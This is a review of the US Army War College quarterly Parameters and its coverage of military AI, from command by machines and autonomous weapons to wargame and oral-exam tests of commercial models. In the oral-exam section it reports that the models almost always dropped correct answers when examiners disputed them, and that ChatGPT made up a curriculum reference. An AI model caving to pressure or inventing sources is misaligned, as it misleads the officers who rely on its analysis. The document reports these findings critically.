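# Parameters, the US Army War College Quarterly, on Military AI and Autonomy

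## What Parameters is and when it turned to AI

Parameters is a quarterly journal of strategy and land warfare that the US Army War College has published since 1971. The college, in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, is the Army's senior school in professional military education, which officers receive during their careers. Its press also publishes monographs. According to Parameters' *Mission Statement*, the press's task is to inform military and civilian decision-makers, along with the teachers and students of the military's schools. The editors describe the quarterly on the page *About This Journal* as continuing education for War College graduates and other senior officers, and for officials and academics who work on national security. The average print run was 4,573 copies an issue over the year before September 2024, according to a filing from that month that the press reprints with its *Contributor's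 Guidelines*.

AI is one of many subjects the journal covers. Thomas K. Adams wrote there in 2001 about machines taking over decisions in war, but the subject came up regularly only in the 2020s, as drones came into wide use in the war in Ukraine and the Army began to bring AI into its work. Some authors argue about who should command when machines work faster than people. Others report on AI tools that soldiers or professors have tried, or draw lessons from weapons already used in combat.

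### Review, format and the disclaimer

Anyone may submit an article. Under the journal's *Policies*, an author first sends an abstract of about 200 words stating the thesis, what is new in it, the method and sources, and why policy and military practitioners would want to read it. If the editors like the abstract and then the manuscript, the article goes to double-blind review, in which author and reviewers do not know each other's names. Reviewers may take up to eight weeks. The editor in chief makes the final decision, according to the US Army War College Press' *Publishing Guide* (2025), which also limits articles to 5,500 words including footnotes.

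An issue usually opens with one or two "In Focus" special commentaries. The press asks for commentaries of 2,500 to 3,000 words, about half the length of a full article. Next come groups of articles on a common theme, which the editors call forums, followed by a regular column and book reviews. Online, the US Army War College lists a separate heading, Parameters Now, beside the quarterly. Readers who disagree with an article can send a reply, and the *Publication Ethics Statement* allows the editors to print it after review.

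Parameters requires every submission to include recommendations that someone could act on. An author who doubts that AI helps commanders must turn that doubt into advice. This probably tilts the journal's writing on AI toward how the Army should adopt it and away from whether it should.

Parameters is an official Army periodical, and the Secretary of the Army has certified that the department needs it for its public business. However, the journal's disclaimer calls its articles "unofficial expressions of opinion" that do not necessarily represent the views of the Army, the War College or any other government agency. Members of the military and employees of the Department of Defense must supply a memo from a public affairs office saying that their text is suitable for release. The memo does not imply agreement with the argument. Still, officers know that an office in their own chain of command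 will review the text first, so if a criticism does not appear in the journal, that is weak evidence that nobody in uniform holds it.

Other military outlets cover the same subjects for different readers. Military Review, from the Army University Press at Fort Leavenworth, serves a broader Army readership and carries more on tactics and operations. Joint Force Quarterly, from the National Defense University, is for readers in all the services. In *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), a team of Navy, Air Force and Army officers, write there about AI and military decisions. Both journals run full-length articles much like those in Parameters. The Modern War Institute at West Point also reaches younger officers, mostly through shorter online commentary such as *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?* It also publishes Modern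 War Journal (2026), whose Winter 2026 issue was about innovation and autonomy. The War College has an online journal for shorter pieces, War Room, where White (2026) warns in *Untying the OODA Loop* that automated prediction may set off runaway crises. That article takes nine minutes to read, less than half as long as a full Parameters article.

### Terms the articles share

Under mission command, the US Army's approach to command, commanders state their intent and let subordinates decide how to carry it out. A brigade commander might tell a battalion to keep the enemy off a bridge until dark, and let the battalion choose where to put its guns.

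A war game is a structured exercise in which people play out a conflict to test plans, tools or decisions. In June 2024, US air defence soldiers at Ansbach in Germany replayed the Battle of Gettysburg as a board game. According to US Army War College Press, players could communicate only by written dispatches that took several turns to arrive. The organisers wanted to show how much depends on the commander's intent when new orders cannot arrive in time.

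An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects, without anyone approving the strike. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a War College monograph, takes the definition from the policy of the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has also been called since September 2025. The department issued the policy as a directive in 2012 and revised it in 2017 and 2023. Deveraux finds that the policy covers in detail how the department approves the development of such weapons but gives little detail on how commanders may use them.

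Two phrases describe how much control a person keeps after a system is activated. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act without that person's input. For example, a drone can release its missile only after the pilot gives the command. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person steps in, as when a missile-defence battery in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles while its crew watches, ready to stop it.

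Deveraux thinks these phrases mislead. People design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to launch it, so in his view a human is always in the loop if those earlier decisions count. He cites Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer and former AI ethics official, who thinks the loop framework "muddles more than it clarifies". Deveraux wants the department to regulate what happens around the launch: how the mission's planners are trained, who can approve it, which targets and situations are restricted, and how the commander is held accountable if it goes wrong.

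He has a point about the words, because two authors can both promise a human in the loop when one means during the planning of an attack and the other means in the last second before impact. But his reasoning stretches far enough to count minefields as a precedent for handing part of the killing to a machine, even though nobody decides who steps on a mine once soldiers have chosen where to lay it.

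A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that sorts information or proposes options for a person who makes the decision. One example is Donovan, a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text or other content. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) uses Donovan as its case study.

### From Adams to the Autumn 2026 forum

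The main articles on AI and autonomy, in order of appearance:

- Winter 2001–02: Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, predicts that weapons will become too fast and too numerous for people to direct.
- 2022: Zachary Kallenborn considers drone swarms as instruments of information warfare.
- Spring 2023: Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue that AI will come to direct human soldiers more often than soldiers direct machines.
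- Summer 2024: Thomas Spahr describes Raven Sentry, an AI system that gave warning of attacks in Afghanistan.
- Winter 2025–26: Blair Wilcox and C. Anthony Pfaff urge a sober approach to generative AI; Sorin Adam Matei and Kyle Parris Reed want AI to condense reports on their way up to commanders and sharpen the guidance that comes back down; Erik Davis explains what cheap drones have done to the old principle of concentrating force.
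- Spring 2026: Michael Carvelli calls for AI-enabled munitions to breach minefields and other obstacles.
- Autumn 2026: Pfaff proposes "cognitive fit" between people and machines as the standard for AI in command; Kevin Boyce, John Nagl and Kristan Wheaton put four commercial AI models through the War College's oral examination; Branko Ruzic compares three ways of acquiring military AI.

The editors reprinted Adams's article in 2011, so his question still held some interest. The War College as a whole took up AI more actively in 2023. The *Recent Publications* list of its research arm, the Strategic Studies Institute, includes a monograph on trust in AI from that February and a June podcast in which Sparrow debated command with Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*. According to the monograph, AI is a concern because the Army has to learn from outsiders how to use it. Expertise in AI lies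 mostly in industry and universities, whereas in the race for the atomic bomb the expertise lay inside the defence establishment.

The journal was slower to turn to AI. Its 2024 index has 44 entries, including columns and review essays, and Spahr's is the only title that mentions AI. It now covers the subject more, but the coverage is concentrated in certain issues. The table shows how many features in the Winter 2025–26, Spring 2026, Summer 2026 and Autumn 2026 issues are mainly about AI or autonomous systems, judging by the titles and abstracts on the contents pages. "Features" includes full articles, commentaries and the regular column.

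| Issue | Released | Features | Mainly on AI or autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | 17 December 2025 | 8 | 2 |
| Spring 2026 | 6 March 2026 | 8 | 1 |
| Summer 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 9 | 0 |
| Autumn 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | | 34 | 6 |

Six of the 34 features, a little more than one in six, are mainly about AI or autonomy. That count excludes Davis's article, which is about the effect of cheap drones in large numbers, because a cheap drone need not be autonomous. Three of the six appeared together in Autumn 2026, when the editors ran a forum on AI. The Summer issue had nothing mainly on the subject, and its articles covered Vietnam, the Irish Civil War and the bargaining model of war, among other topics. The War College does have a professional conversation about AI, but its quarterly remains a general journal of strategy.

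The Winter 2026–27 issue is also out. One of its five listed features, by Dwayne Wood and Christine Duprow, is about generative AI as an aid to judgement in military institutions. The other four cover the industrial limits of combat power, synthetic rubber in the Second World War, Egypt and the Gulf states, and US policy toward Afghanistan.

### The editor's own part

C. Anthony Pfaff is the journal's editor in chief and directs both the Strategic Studies Institute and the War College's press. He co-wrote the commentary that opened the Winter 2025–26 issue and was sole author of the one that opened Autumn 2026, so two of the six AI features in the table are his. In his letter introducing the Autumn issue, he called his own analysis "a crucial blueprint" for the design of command structures.

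Pfaff has the final say on articles as editor in chief and on monographs as the institute's director. He signed the foreword to Deveraux's monograph, and the press's list of *Content Posted in 2026* includes another of his own works, *Fighting with Data*, on designing AI-enabled systems for mission command.

Editors of professional journals often write for them, and Pfaff has published on the ethics of military technology for years. But since the articles are unofficial, the journal can have a "stance" on AI only in the sense of a pattern across its authors. A reader who finds the same concern in two lead commentaries, about whether AI suits the people who must use it, could easily mistake it for a settled view at the War College, but Pfaff had a hand in both. Agreement from other writers is better evidence of a pattern. Spahr's article came out in 2024, a year in which Antulio Echevarria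 was editor in chief, and Sparrow and Henschke wrote from outside the US military. Pfaff also included writers with a different emphasis in the Autumn forum. Ruzic, whose article he published in the same issue as his own, attributes the American problem to how the Pentagon buys AI and wants procurement to change first.

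## Arguments about who will command, people or machines

### When battle moves too fast for people

Thomas Adams, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, made the earliest argument in Parameters that machines will push people out of command. He published it during the first months of the war in Afghanistan, just as President George W. Bush said at The Citadel, a military college, that the armed forces did not have enough unmanned vehicles. Paul Mann summarised Adams's reasoning in an Aviation Week and Space Technology article that I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted on a pilots' forum.

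Adams argued that new weapons would make battle too complex for people to direct. The weapons would search for and analyse targets, help decide whether to attack, choose and release munitions, and report the results. Adams thought people would lose control mainly because of the automated information systems linking these tasks. Once such systems exist, he wrote, the difference between a machine that helps with a decision and one that decides alone "is a matter of programming". The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that technology could equip the warrior but never replace him. Adams replied that computers had not begun to approach their theoretical limits.

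Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, read Adams as saying that because AI speeds up battle and leaves people less time to think, competition may give armies little choice but to hand many decisions to it.

This argument is most convincing when people have only seconds to decide, as when a mortar round is on its way. It is less convincing for slower decisions, since a general choosing where to attack next week has days to decide, however fast the weapons are. The phrase "a matter of programming" also confuses what a machine can do with what an army allows it to do. The US Army has distinguished between the two for years in at least one weapon.

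### Which half of the team gives the orders

That weapon is C-RAM, the counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, in which a radar and computers control a fast-firing Gatling gun. It has been in operation since 2010. C-RAM can engage and destroy a target without supervision, but US doctrine requires a human to authorise the engagement so that the gun does not fire on friendly forces.

Paul Scharre takes C-RAM as a model for what he calls centaur warfighting. The centaur's human upper half stands for the people, who are in charge, and its horse half for the machines, which contribute speed, sensors and strength. He argues that machines are better at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people are better at handling the unexpected and making moral judgements, so in most cases a team should do better than either alone.

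Sparrow and Henschke, philosophers in Australia and the Netherlands, expect that in many teams an AI, rather than a person, will direct the people who do the physical work. They compare such a team to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

Their main premise is that AI is better at mental tasks than robots are at physical ones. Seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be harder to automate than chess and mathematics, which early AI researchers had expected to be the hard part. Drones make this less obvious because they don't have to climb stairs or pick things up. Armies still need people to move ammunition, build fortifications and clear buildings, and navies need them to load weapons and service engines. Choosing targets can be easier for a machine than it sounds. If every enemy tank in an area is a legitimate target, the software only has to tell tanks from civilian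 vehicles.

Amazon's warehouses already work like this. Software decides what to ship and tells workers, through handheld devices, what to collect and where to find it. Goods have no fixed place because the software stores them wherever they will be quickest to collect, so workers could not find them without it.

Sparrow and Henschke also cite Adams's point about the rising speed of battle. They then argue that commanders have a moral duty not to expose their soldiers to unnecessary risk. If AI direction would prevent friendly fire and find threats sooner, commanders may have a duty to put their soldiers under it.

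AI could come to command soldiers without anyone appointing it as a commander. The Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and in 2022 it asked industry about adding an AI "digital battlefield assistant". People tend to over-trust machines that are usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A soldier who ignores a warning from a system that draws on drones and satellites may also get others killed. Sparrow and Henschke think the assistant's advice will eventually carry the force of an order. They suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict it and so is only nominally in the loop.

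The Amazon warehouse offers little evidence about whether machines will direct soldiers in an infantry fight. Amazon controls the building, the shelves and the labels, and nobody inside is trying to deceive the software, whereas an enemy puts out decoys and attacks the network. The example does make it likely that machines will direct soldiers in military stores and logistics, which is where Sparrow and Henschke are most confident.

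Sparrow and Henschke's premise about robots could also go out of date, and ground robots in Ukraine are a natural test of it. If a soldier drives a supply robot by remote control, the premise still holds, because a person is judging the mud and the cover. However, that team is a centaur, working on the kind of ground where Sparrow and Henschke expected minotaurs. A robot that found its own way through rubble and loaded a gun at the other end would count against the premise. Even then, people might not stay in charge. Sparrow and Henschke worry that software that could cope with rough ground would also make AI better at planning and directing operations.

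Soldiers have a moral duty to follow the machine only if its judgement is better than theirs. Sparrow and Henschke accept this condition, writing that soldiers who overrule AI endanger others "once the performance of AI reaches a certain level". But automation bias may lead people to defer to a system before anyone has established that they should. Over-trust could therefore explain how an AI ends up in charge, but it doesn't justify putting one there.

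Part of the disagreement with Scharre is about words. He counts a team as a centaur even when the human is only on the loop, and he thinks this may become necessary as battle speeds up. Sparrow and Henschke call that a generous idea of being in charge. They also concede that their contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn, and that which one a team is depends on whom one counts as part of it. If an AI leads a squad and a human captain commands the AI, the squad is a minotaur and the company is a centaur. The rest of the disagreement depends on how often C-RAM operators refuse an engagement and how often they are right to refuse, but Sparrow and Henschke give no figures.

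*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) raises concerns about its forecast that machines will command people. An AI general might use soldiers as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful machine. Evidence that machine command keeps more soldiers alive would answer the fear that it wastes lives, but not two other objections. The first draws on Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as tools. It is hard to see how a machine could show that kind of respect. The second draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person subject to someone's arbitrary power is not free. A machine's power may always be arbitrary, because it cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons. In the paper's podcast version, Sparrow added that machines can now produce what look like reasons but do not stand behind them as a person does.

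Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both objections but point out that human officers also send soldiers to their deaths, and that soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist. The point about consent is less persuasive for conscripts. They also ask whom parents should blame if their child is killed after a machine sends them into battle. They expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible.

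### Filtering what commanders see

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) takes the more optimistic view that AI could help human commanders keep control by protecting them from too much information. It draws on research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Field units produce far more data than a headquarters can use. Matei and Reed argue that mission command depends on an uneven flow, with plenty of detail going up and short guidance about intent coming down.

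They want AI to manage this flow in two steps. Condensation turns raw video, reports and sensor readings into structured databases that link people, places and events. Distillation then picks out what a particular commander needs, guided by a short list of questions the commander has set. A battalion commander who would have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges gets one message warning that the main supply route is compromised and recommending another route. Shorter messages also help when the enemy is disrupting communications.

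Matei and Reed cite the minotaur argument and respond that the Army should not surrender control to algorithms. They want AI to offer options and a human to keep the final authority, but their own opening scene shows how hard that intention would be to carry out. A fictional Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut gets an alert that a suspected armoured column has halted nearby. The software suggests that the site may be an artillery staging point. He requests a strike without going through the full video feeds or the reports behind them, so he makes the decision using information the software selected. If it had filtered out a report of civilians sheltering in the ravine, he would have had no reason to ask about them.

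They propose to measure the system by how much data comes in, how long the software takes to make it usable, how quickly a detection leads to action, and how much commanders trust the results. They have some evidence on speed from a simulation run by West Point students, in which AI decision aids cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 11.0 minutes to 7.7.

The measure of trust is more doubtful. Matei and Reed would track how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations, but that number rises both when the advice is good and when commanders have stopped thinking about it. A better test would have officers read a sample of what the software left out and count the reports that would have changed a decision. Matei and Reed also describe a French-designed process in which staff check the accuracy of alerts, but that would catch false alarms more easily than omissions.

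Matei and Reed's design could also encourage micromanagement. Higher headquarters would see the whole battlefield in depth, while the captain would see only what he needs for his task. A general who knows more than the captain will be tempted to overrule him. Matei and Reed acknowledge the danger, but they rely mainly on senior officers to hold back.

### When people stop checking

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that the military asks the wrong question when it asks whether an AI model is reliable enough to trust. He borrows a distinction from John Kay and Mervyn King's *Radical Uncertainty* between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data and computing power help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution.

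Whether a vehicle is a tank is a puzzle, so someone can check the image and retrain the model if it was wrong. A commander cannot check an AI's answer to a mystery, such as what the enemy intends to do, before acting on it. Even the outcome may not show whether the answer was sound, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

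Reliability can also do harm by making people less vigilant, a point Pfaff takes from *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, by John Zerilli and colleagues. People who only monitor a screen lose focus, and their unused skills fade. They also come to trust a system that is nearly always right, even when they know it sometimes fails. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, and that systems that fail more often are typically safer because people watch them more closely.

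A more accurate system could be more dangerous if it makes the staff checking it less alert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and an alert staff catches 95, so five get through. A better system makes only ten errors, but the staff has relaxed and catches three, so seven get through and the better system is more dangerous. If a third system makes only one error and nobody catches it, that system is the safest of the three. Over-trust is therefore worst when a machine is accurate enough for people to relax but still wrong often enough to matter. The severity of the errors also matters, since one missed warning can do more harm than many misidentified trucks.

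An army could find out where its own systems fall by planting known errors in their output during training and counting how many the staff catch. This test works for problems with known answers, but not for forecasts of what a real enemy will do next month, because nobody can plant a known error in them.

### Judging people and machines together

For such cases Pfaff proposes cognitive fit, meaning how well the whole system of people, software, data and procedures suits the environment where it works. He argues that soldiers already judge combat units this way, by how well their parts work together. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), the monograph behind the commentary, gives the example of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support staff used AI to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq War. Staff members called the experience "fighting with data".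 In such a system, machines do more of the sorting and matching while people spend more of their time interpreting the information, and a test of the software alone would miss that interpretation.

Fit has three parts:

- **Representational fit:** the system detects what is relevant and presents it accurately and clearly, without costing the staff too much effort.
- **Inferential fit:** people and machines together produce explanations that are plausible, coherent and suited to the context, and that do not depend on spurious correlations.
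- **Adaptive fit:** those explanations lead to timely decisions, and the results lead the staff to revise its picture.

Commanders would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that the system's understanding was drifting away from events.

The monograph opens with an example to which these tests can be applied. Sensors detect a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. An AI model flags their spacing as unusual, too wide for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The staff suspects a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defence. The staff then tells the system to look for electromagnetic signals, supply vehicles and patterns of communication, while the model searches earlier reports for a precedent.

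Representational fit requires that the display show the vehicles' true positions and that the staff be able to see what is odd about their spacing. If the model has misclassified farm machinery as armour, there may be no anomaly to explain.

Inferential fit depends on whether the staff can tell the possible explanations apart. An air-defence unit would probably emit radar signals at some point and need supplies, whereas a feint might do neither. If the model favoured the feint only because widely spaced vehicles were usually decoys in its training data, it would be making the same kind of mistake as an image classifier Pfaff mentions, which seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but was responding to snow in the background.

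Suppose the search finds supply trucks but no radar. Before the vehicles move, a staff with good adaptive fit would become less confident that this is a feint and look for an air-defence unit with its radar switched off. A staff that kept to the original plan would fail this test, however good its software was.

An army could measure some of this before a battle. It could put real vehicles in a valley and count how many the system finds. It could test inference in a war game, where the officer playing the enemy can reveal afterwards what he intended. It could also cut off a sensor halfway through and time how long the staff takes to adjust. The War College has already tried AI tools in a war game and an oral examination.

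The result is hard to apply to a real war. Pfaff objects to reliability scores because past performance is a poor guide to how a system will do in a new situation, and the same objection applies to a fit score from an exercise. He accepts in the monograph that commanders resolve this kind of uncertainty only when they see whether an action achieved its goal. Even then, a single result is weak evidence, since he says the best available plan can fail.

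Pfaff compares the standard of fit to that of a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. But a predator hunts repeatedly, while a commander may face only a few decisions on which a campaign depends. Fit therefore looks most useful as a running check on small, frequent decisions, such as those in targeting, where a staff can compare many judgements with their results. It helps less with a single large judgement about enemy intent, the kind of problem for which Pfaff thinks reliability is inadequate.

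### What argument can settle

Sparrow and Henschke point out that anyone who thinks it wrong for a machine to send soldiers into danger will struggle to explain why a machine may decide which enemies to kill. An army that wants autonomous weapons but rejects AI commanders has to find a relevant difference between the two. It might say that it owes its own soldiers a duty of care that it does not owe the enemy, but that would not satisfy someone who objects to machines making any decisions about human life. Battlefield data would not settle this disagreement because it is about what people owe one another.

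Who will command in practice depends on how people behave when they work with these systems, so argument cannot settle the question. Adams made his case 25 years ago, and even if his logic is sound, no one can use it to predict when battle will become too fast for people. Army units could start to study this behavior by counting how often operators overrule a machine, how many useful reports a filter leaves out, and how many planted errors a tired staff catches.

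## Tests of AI at the War College and in the field

### Donovan in a war game

In late May 2025 the War College gave planners Donovan, a generative AI planning assistant from Scale AI, to use in a week-long war game played at the secret level. The college's Center for Strategic Leadership ran the game. Wilcox and Pfaff report poor results in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*.

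Donovan could not do arithmetic, so when planners asked how long a unit would take to move, it generated a figure from patterns in its data. It also could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It lost track of earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory, so it learned little from working with them.

Scale AI did not fix these faults, and Wilcox and Pfaff blame the way the government paid for the software. The planners knew what was wrong with Donovan, but the money came from a programme of experiments, the Global Integration Dominance Experiment, which could pay for licences but not for further development. Vendors complained of a related problem at a Pentagon conference that September, saying they had trouble getting useful feedback from operational users.

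Wilcox and Pfaff want the Army to invest in war games at its schools as a "stress test" for commercial AI. Officers would identify a system's limits and turn them into requirements for the companies to meet. To pay for the fixes, the center is considering joint research agreements with companies and federal funding for small-business research. It also planned a game for the new Western Hemisphere Command in spring 2026 to set standards for judging generative AI. Wilcox and Pfaff warn against using AI only to speed up existing staff work. Armies made a similar mistake with early tanks by assigning them to the infantry, which limited them to walking pace.

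The commentary doesn't report how many movement times Donovan got wrong, or how a staff without it performed on the same tasks. A reader can't tell whether the errors would have ruined a plan or only inconvenienced the people checking it. The game exposed an arithmetic problem that engineers know how to fix by connecting the language model to a calculator or a route-planning program. That makes the complaint about funding more persuasive.

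Two exercises in July 2025 also used Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that one team built on a plan from Donovan that ignored resource limits. When the players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, one still said, "The machine said it was okay." In the other exercise, about a Chinese cyberattack, Donovan's output never mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this omission as a sign that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent.

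The Taiwan example is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The students did not bring up Taiwan either, and only an experienced facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, yet they also argue that these models lack the ability "by the nature of their very design". A single omission by a system running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, can't establish that. The example of the team that deferred to a bad plan is more informative, because the players had already seen that the plan was wrong.

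### Four AI models take the oral examination

In February and March 2026, War College faculty gave four commercial AI models the oral examination that students take after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes the test.

Students see 12 possible questions beforehand, and examiners who have not taught them choose three. For each, the student speaks for about five minutes and then answers follow-up questions on any topic for ten. Answers must draw on at least two courses and use historical or current examples. The examiners separately grade how well the student integrates course concepts, thinks strategically and communicates. Students need at least a B in all three to pass, and those who fail retake the exam with different examiners.

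In the trial, which the college calls MilBench, eight faculty members in three panels used the same questions and grading rubric. Each panel examined all four models, speaking to them through the companies' voice modes. The models received no syllabus or course readings. Sessions lasted between 15 minutes and an hour.

Boyce and colleagues converted the letter grades to the college's grade-point scale, on which an A-plus is 4.33, an A is 4.00 and a B is 3.00:

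| Model | Mean grade | Lowest and highest category score | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

Claude set out a framework, named the stakeholders and constraints, and worked through the problem. With one panel, its opening answers lasted nine or ten minutes, and the examiners had to interrupt. The other models usually stopped within a minute. ChatGPT's answers averaged about 30 seconds even when the examiners asked for at least five minutes, and one examiner called them "buzzwordy". ChatGPT also presented an outdated Pentagon acquisition process as current and made up a reference to the college's curriculum.

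All four models got worse as the session went on. Gemini declined most, and after 10 to 15 minutes its voice became garbled and its answers repetitive. Examiners on more than one panel compared it to "a student who got tired". By 20 minutes, Grok was answering in clipped fragments.

This decline matters for anyone who wants an AI adviser in a headquarters, where a conversation may go on all day. But the trial cannot show how much of the decline came from the models' reasoning and how much from their voice software, since garbled audio may have led examiners to mark down the content too. Running the same questions in text, with the same number of follow-ups, would separate the two causes.

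The models also gave way when examiners challenged them. In the article's two examples, the criticism may have been fair. Grok agreed to "pull back from the tactical layer" when told that its answer was too operational, and Claude replied "You're right" when an examiner pointed out a planning error. Wheaton describes a more serious problem in *Your Oral Exam Won't Save You* (2026), on the blog Sources and Methods. He writes that when examiners disputed something a model had got right, it almost always abandoned the correct answer. Neither account includes a count of these reversals, and Boyce and colleagues note that students under pressure sometimes give way too.

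### How far to trust the grades

The claim that all four models passed is questionable. ChatGPT's lowest category score was 2.67, a B-minus, and a student with a B-minus in any category fails. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that an individual category "may have failed" but rely on combined grades, which ranged from B to A. Examiners graded separately before they conferred, so a panel may have raised the B-minus after discussion. Even so, the college held ChatGPT to a slightly lower standard than it sets for its officers.

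All eight examiners knew that they were grading AI, and their surveys suggest that this may have made some of them generous and others harsh. Frequent users of language models rated the AI below average, while an examiner who used them only occasionally was pleasantly surprised. Another examiner gave grades averaging in the A range but predicted below-average or failing grades in the survey afterwards. Boyce and colleagues propose that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts.

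At least one author, Nagl, also appears to have been an examiner. The article thanks seven of the eight examiners by name, and it says Claude named Nagl as a leading thinker on counterinsurgency "without realizing who was on the panel". A photo caption from War Room (2026) says Boyce and Wheaton administered the exams beside two of the named examiners, but Boyce and Wheaton may not have given grades. An author who helps to grade the subjects of his own study has a stake in the result, and Claude, which received the highest marks, had praised Nagl in his presence.

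The statistics overstate how certain Claude's lead is. Boyce and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the models' average grades with the spread of grades within each model. They report a probability below one in a thousand that chance alone would produce such a gap. But the test treats every category score as independent evidence, and an examiner's three scores for a single performance, for concepts, thinking and communication, will tend to rise and fall together. The same examiners also graded all four models, and some grade more strictly than others.

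A more cautious analysis would treat each panel as one judgement. Claude came first with all three. If the four models were equally good, one of them would come first with all three panels about one time in 16 by chance. The gap was more than half a letter grade, which makes luck less likely than that. Claude probably did best in these sessions, but three panels are too few to support odds of a thousand to one.

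The number of scores is also slightly inconsistent, since the table adds up to 57 but the reported result, F(3, 54), implies 58, the figure given in a note. The version that Boyce and colleagues put online in the spring has the same mismatch. It makes little difference, because recalculating from the table gives an F of about 19, compared with the published 17.90. However, each complete set of grades should contain three scores, so totals of 13 and 16 suggest that some grades are missing, and the article does not explain why.

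All four companies have since replaced the models tested, so the ranking is no use for choosing a model today. The college has published the prompt, rubrics and analysis script, so other military schools can run the examination with their own faculty.

Wheaton thinks the result exposes a weakness in the exam. When he reviewed the examiners' questions, he found that most checked whether the answer had covered the expected material. Once it had, the examiners often moved on. One explained, "We're not here to play stump the chump." In his post, Wheaton recommends spending most of the exam on follow-up questions and deliberately challenging something the student got right.

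He also complains that one system gave nearly the same answer when three different panels asked it the same question, whereas a student would have noticed the repetition and adapted. That comparison is unfair unless the system could remember the earlier sessions, since a student with no memory of them might repeat himself too. A commander might also welcome a staff officer whose analysis did not change from one day to the next.

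Boyce and colleagues draw conclusions about military use that go beyond their evidence. They write that whether AI can make high-stakes strategic decisions is "beyond the scope of this study", but soon afterwards they say that these systems are not ready for roles in which leaders would depend on them in high-stakes situations. The systems' tendency to give way is a good reason for caution. But nobody in the examination had to make a decision, and the college did not put human students through the same sessions for comparison.

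### Predicting attacks in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry, a model that estimated the risk of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, had a narrower task than Donovan, and its estimates could be checked against events. Thomas Spahr, a retired colonel who now teaches intelligence at the War College, described it in Parameters in 2024. Intelligence officers and private engineers built it as American forces there shrank and had fewer people and sensors to warn of attacks. The model looked for links between past attacks and unclassified information such as weather, calendar events, news reports and commercial satellite images, then estimated which district and provincial centres were at greater risk.

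Spahr reports that by October 2020 an attack followed about 70 percent of the system's high-probability warnings. He considered the system comparable in accuracy to human analysts, but much faster. The project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021.

This is better evidence than an examiner's opinion, because the insurgents decided whether each prediction came true and had no interest in how the software scored. But the percentage leaves out attacks that came without warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gave ten warnings and attacks followed seven of them. If insurgents carried out 14 attacks in that period, the system missed half of them. The percentage also needs a comparison with how often attacks happened anyway, since in a district that insurgents attacked most weeks, a warning every week would usually be right.

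Acting on a warning can also distort the score. If a commander reinforces a district centre and the insurgents stay away, the warning may have saved lives, yet it counts as a false alarm. An army could avoid this in a trial by recording predictions without passing them to commanders, but few officers would want to withhold a warning that might be right.

### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the War College, asked officers what would make them trust AI. In October 2023, he ran two survey experiments among students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services draw future generals and admirals.

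*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the more detailed survey. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enabled technology in a war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in it from one to five. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one raised or lowered trust. According to *Trust but Verify*, written for the Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings.

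Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust, which fell by 0.31 on a scale from zero to one when deaths went from the lowest level to the highest. Officers also preferred systems that were very precise, left people some control and operated under regulation. Average trust was about the same under international rules (0.67) as under American ones (0.66). Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference.

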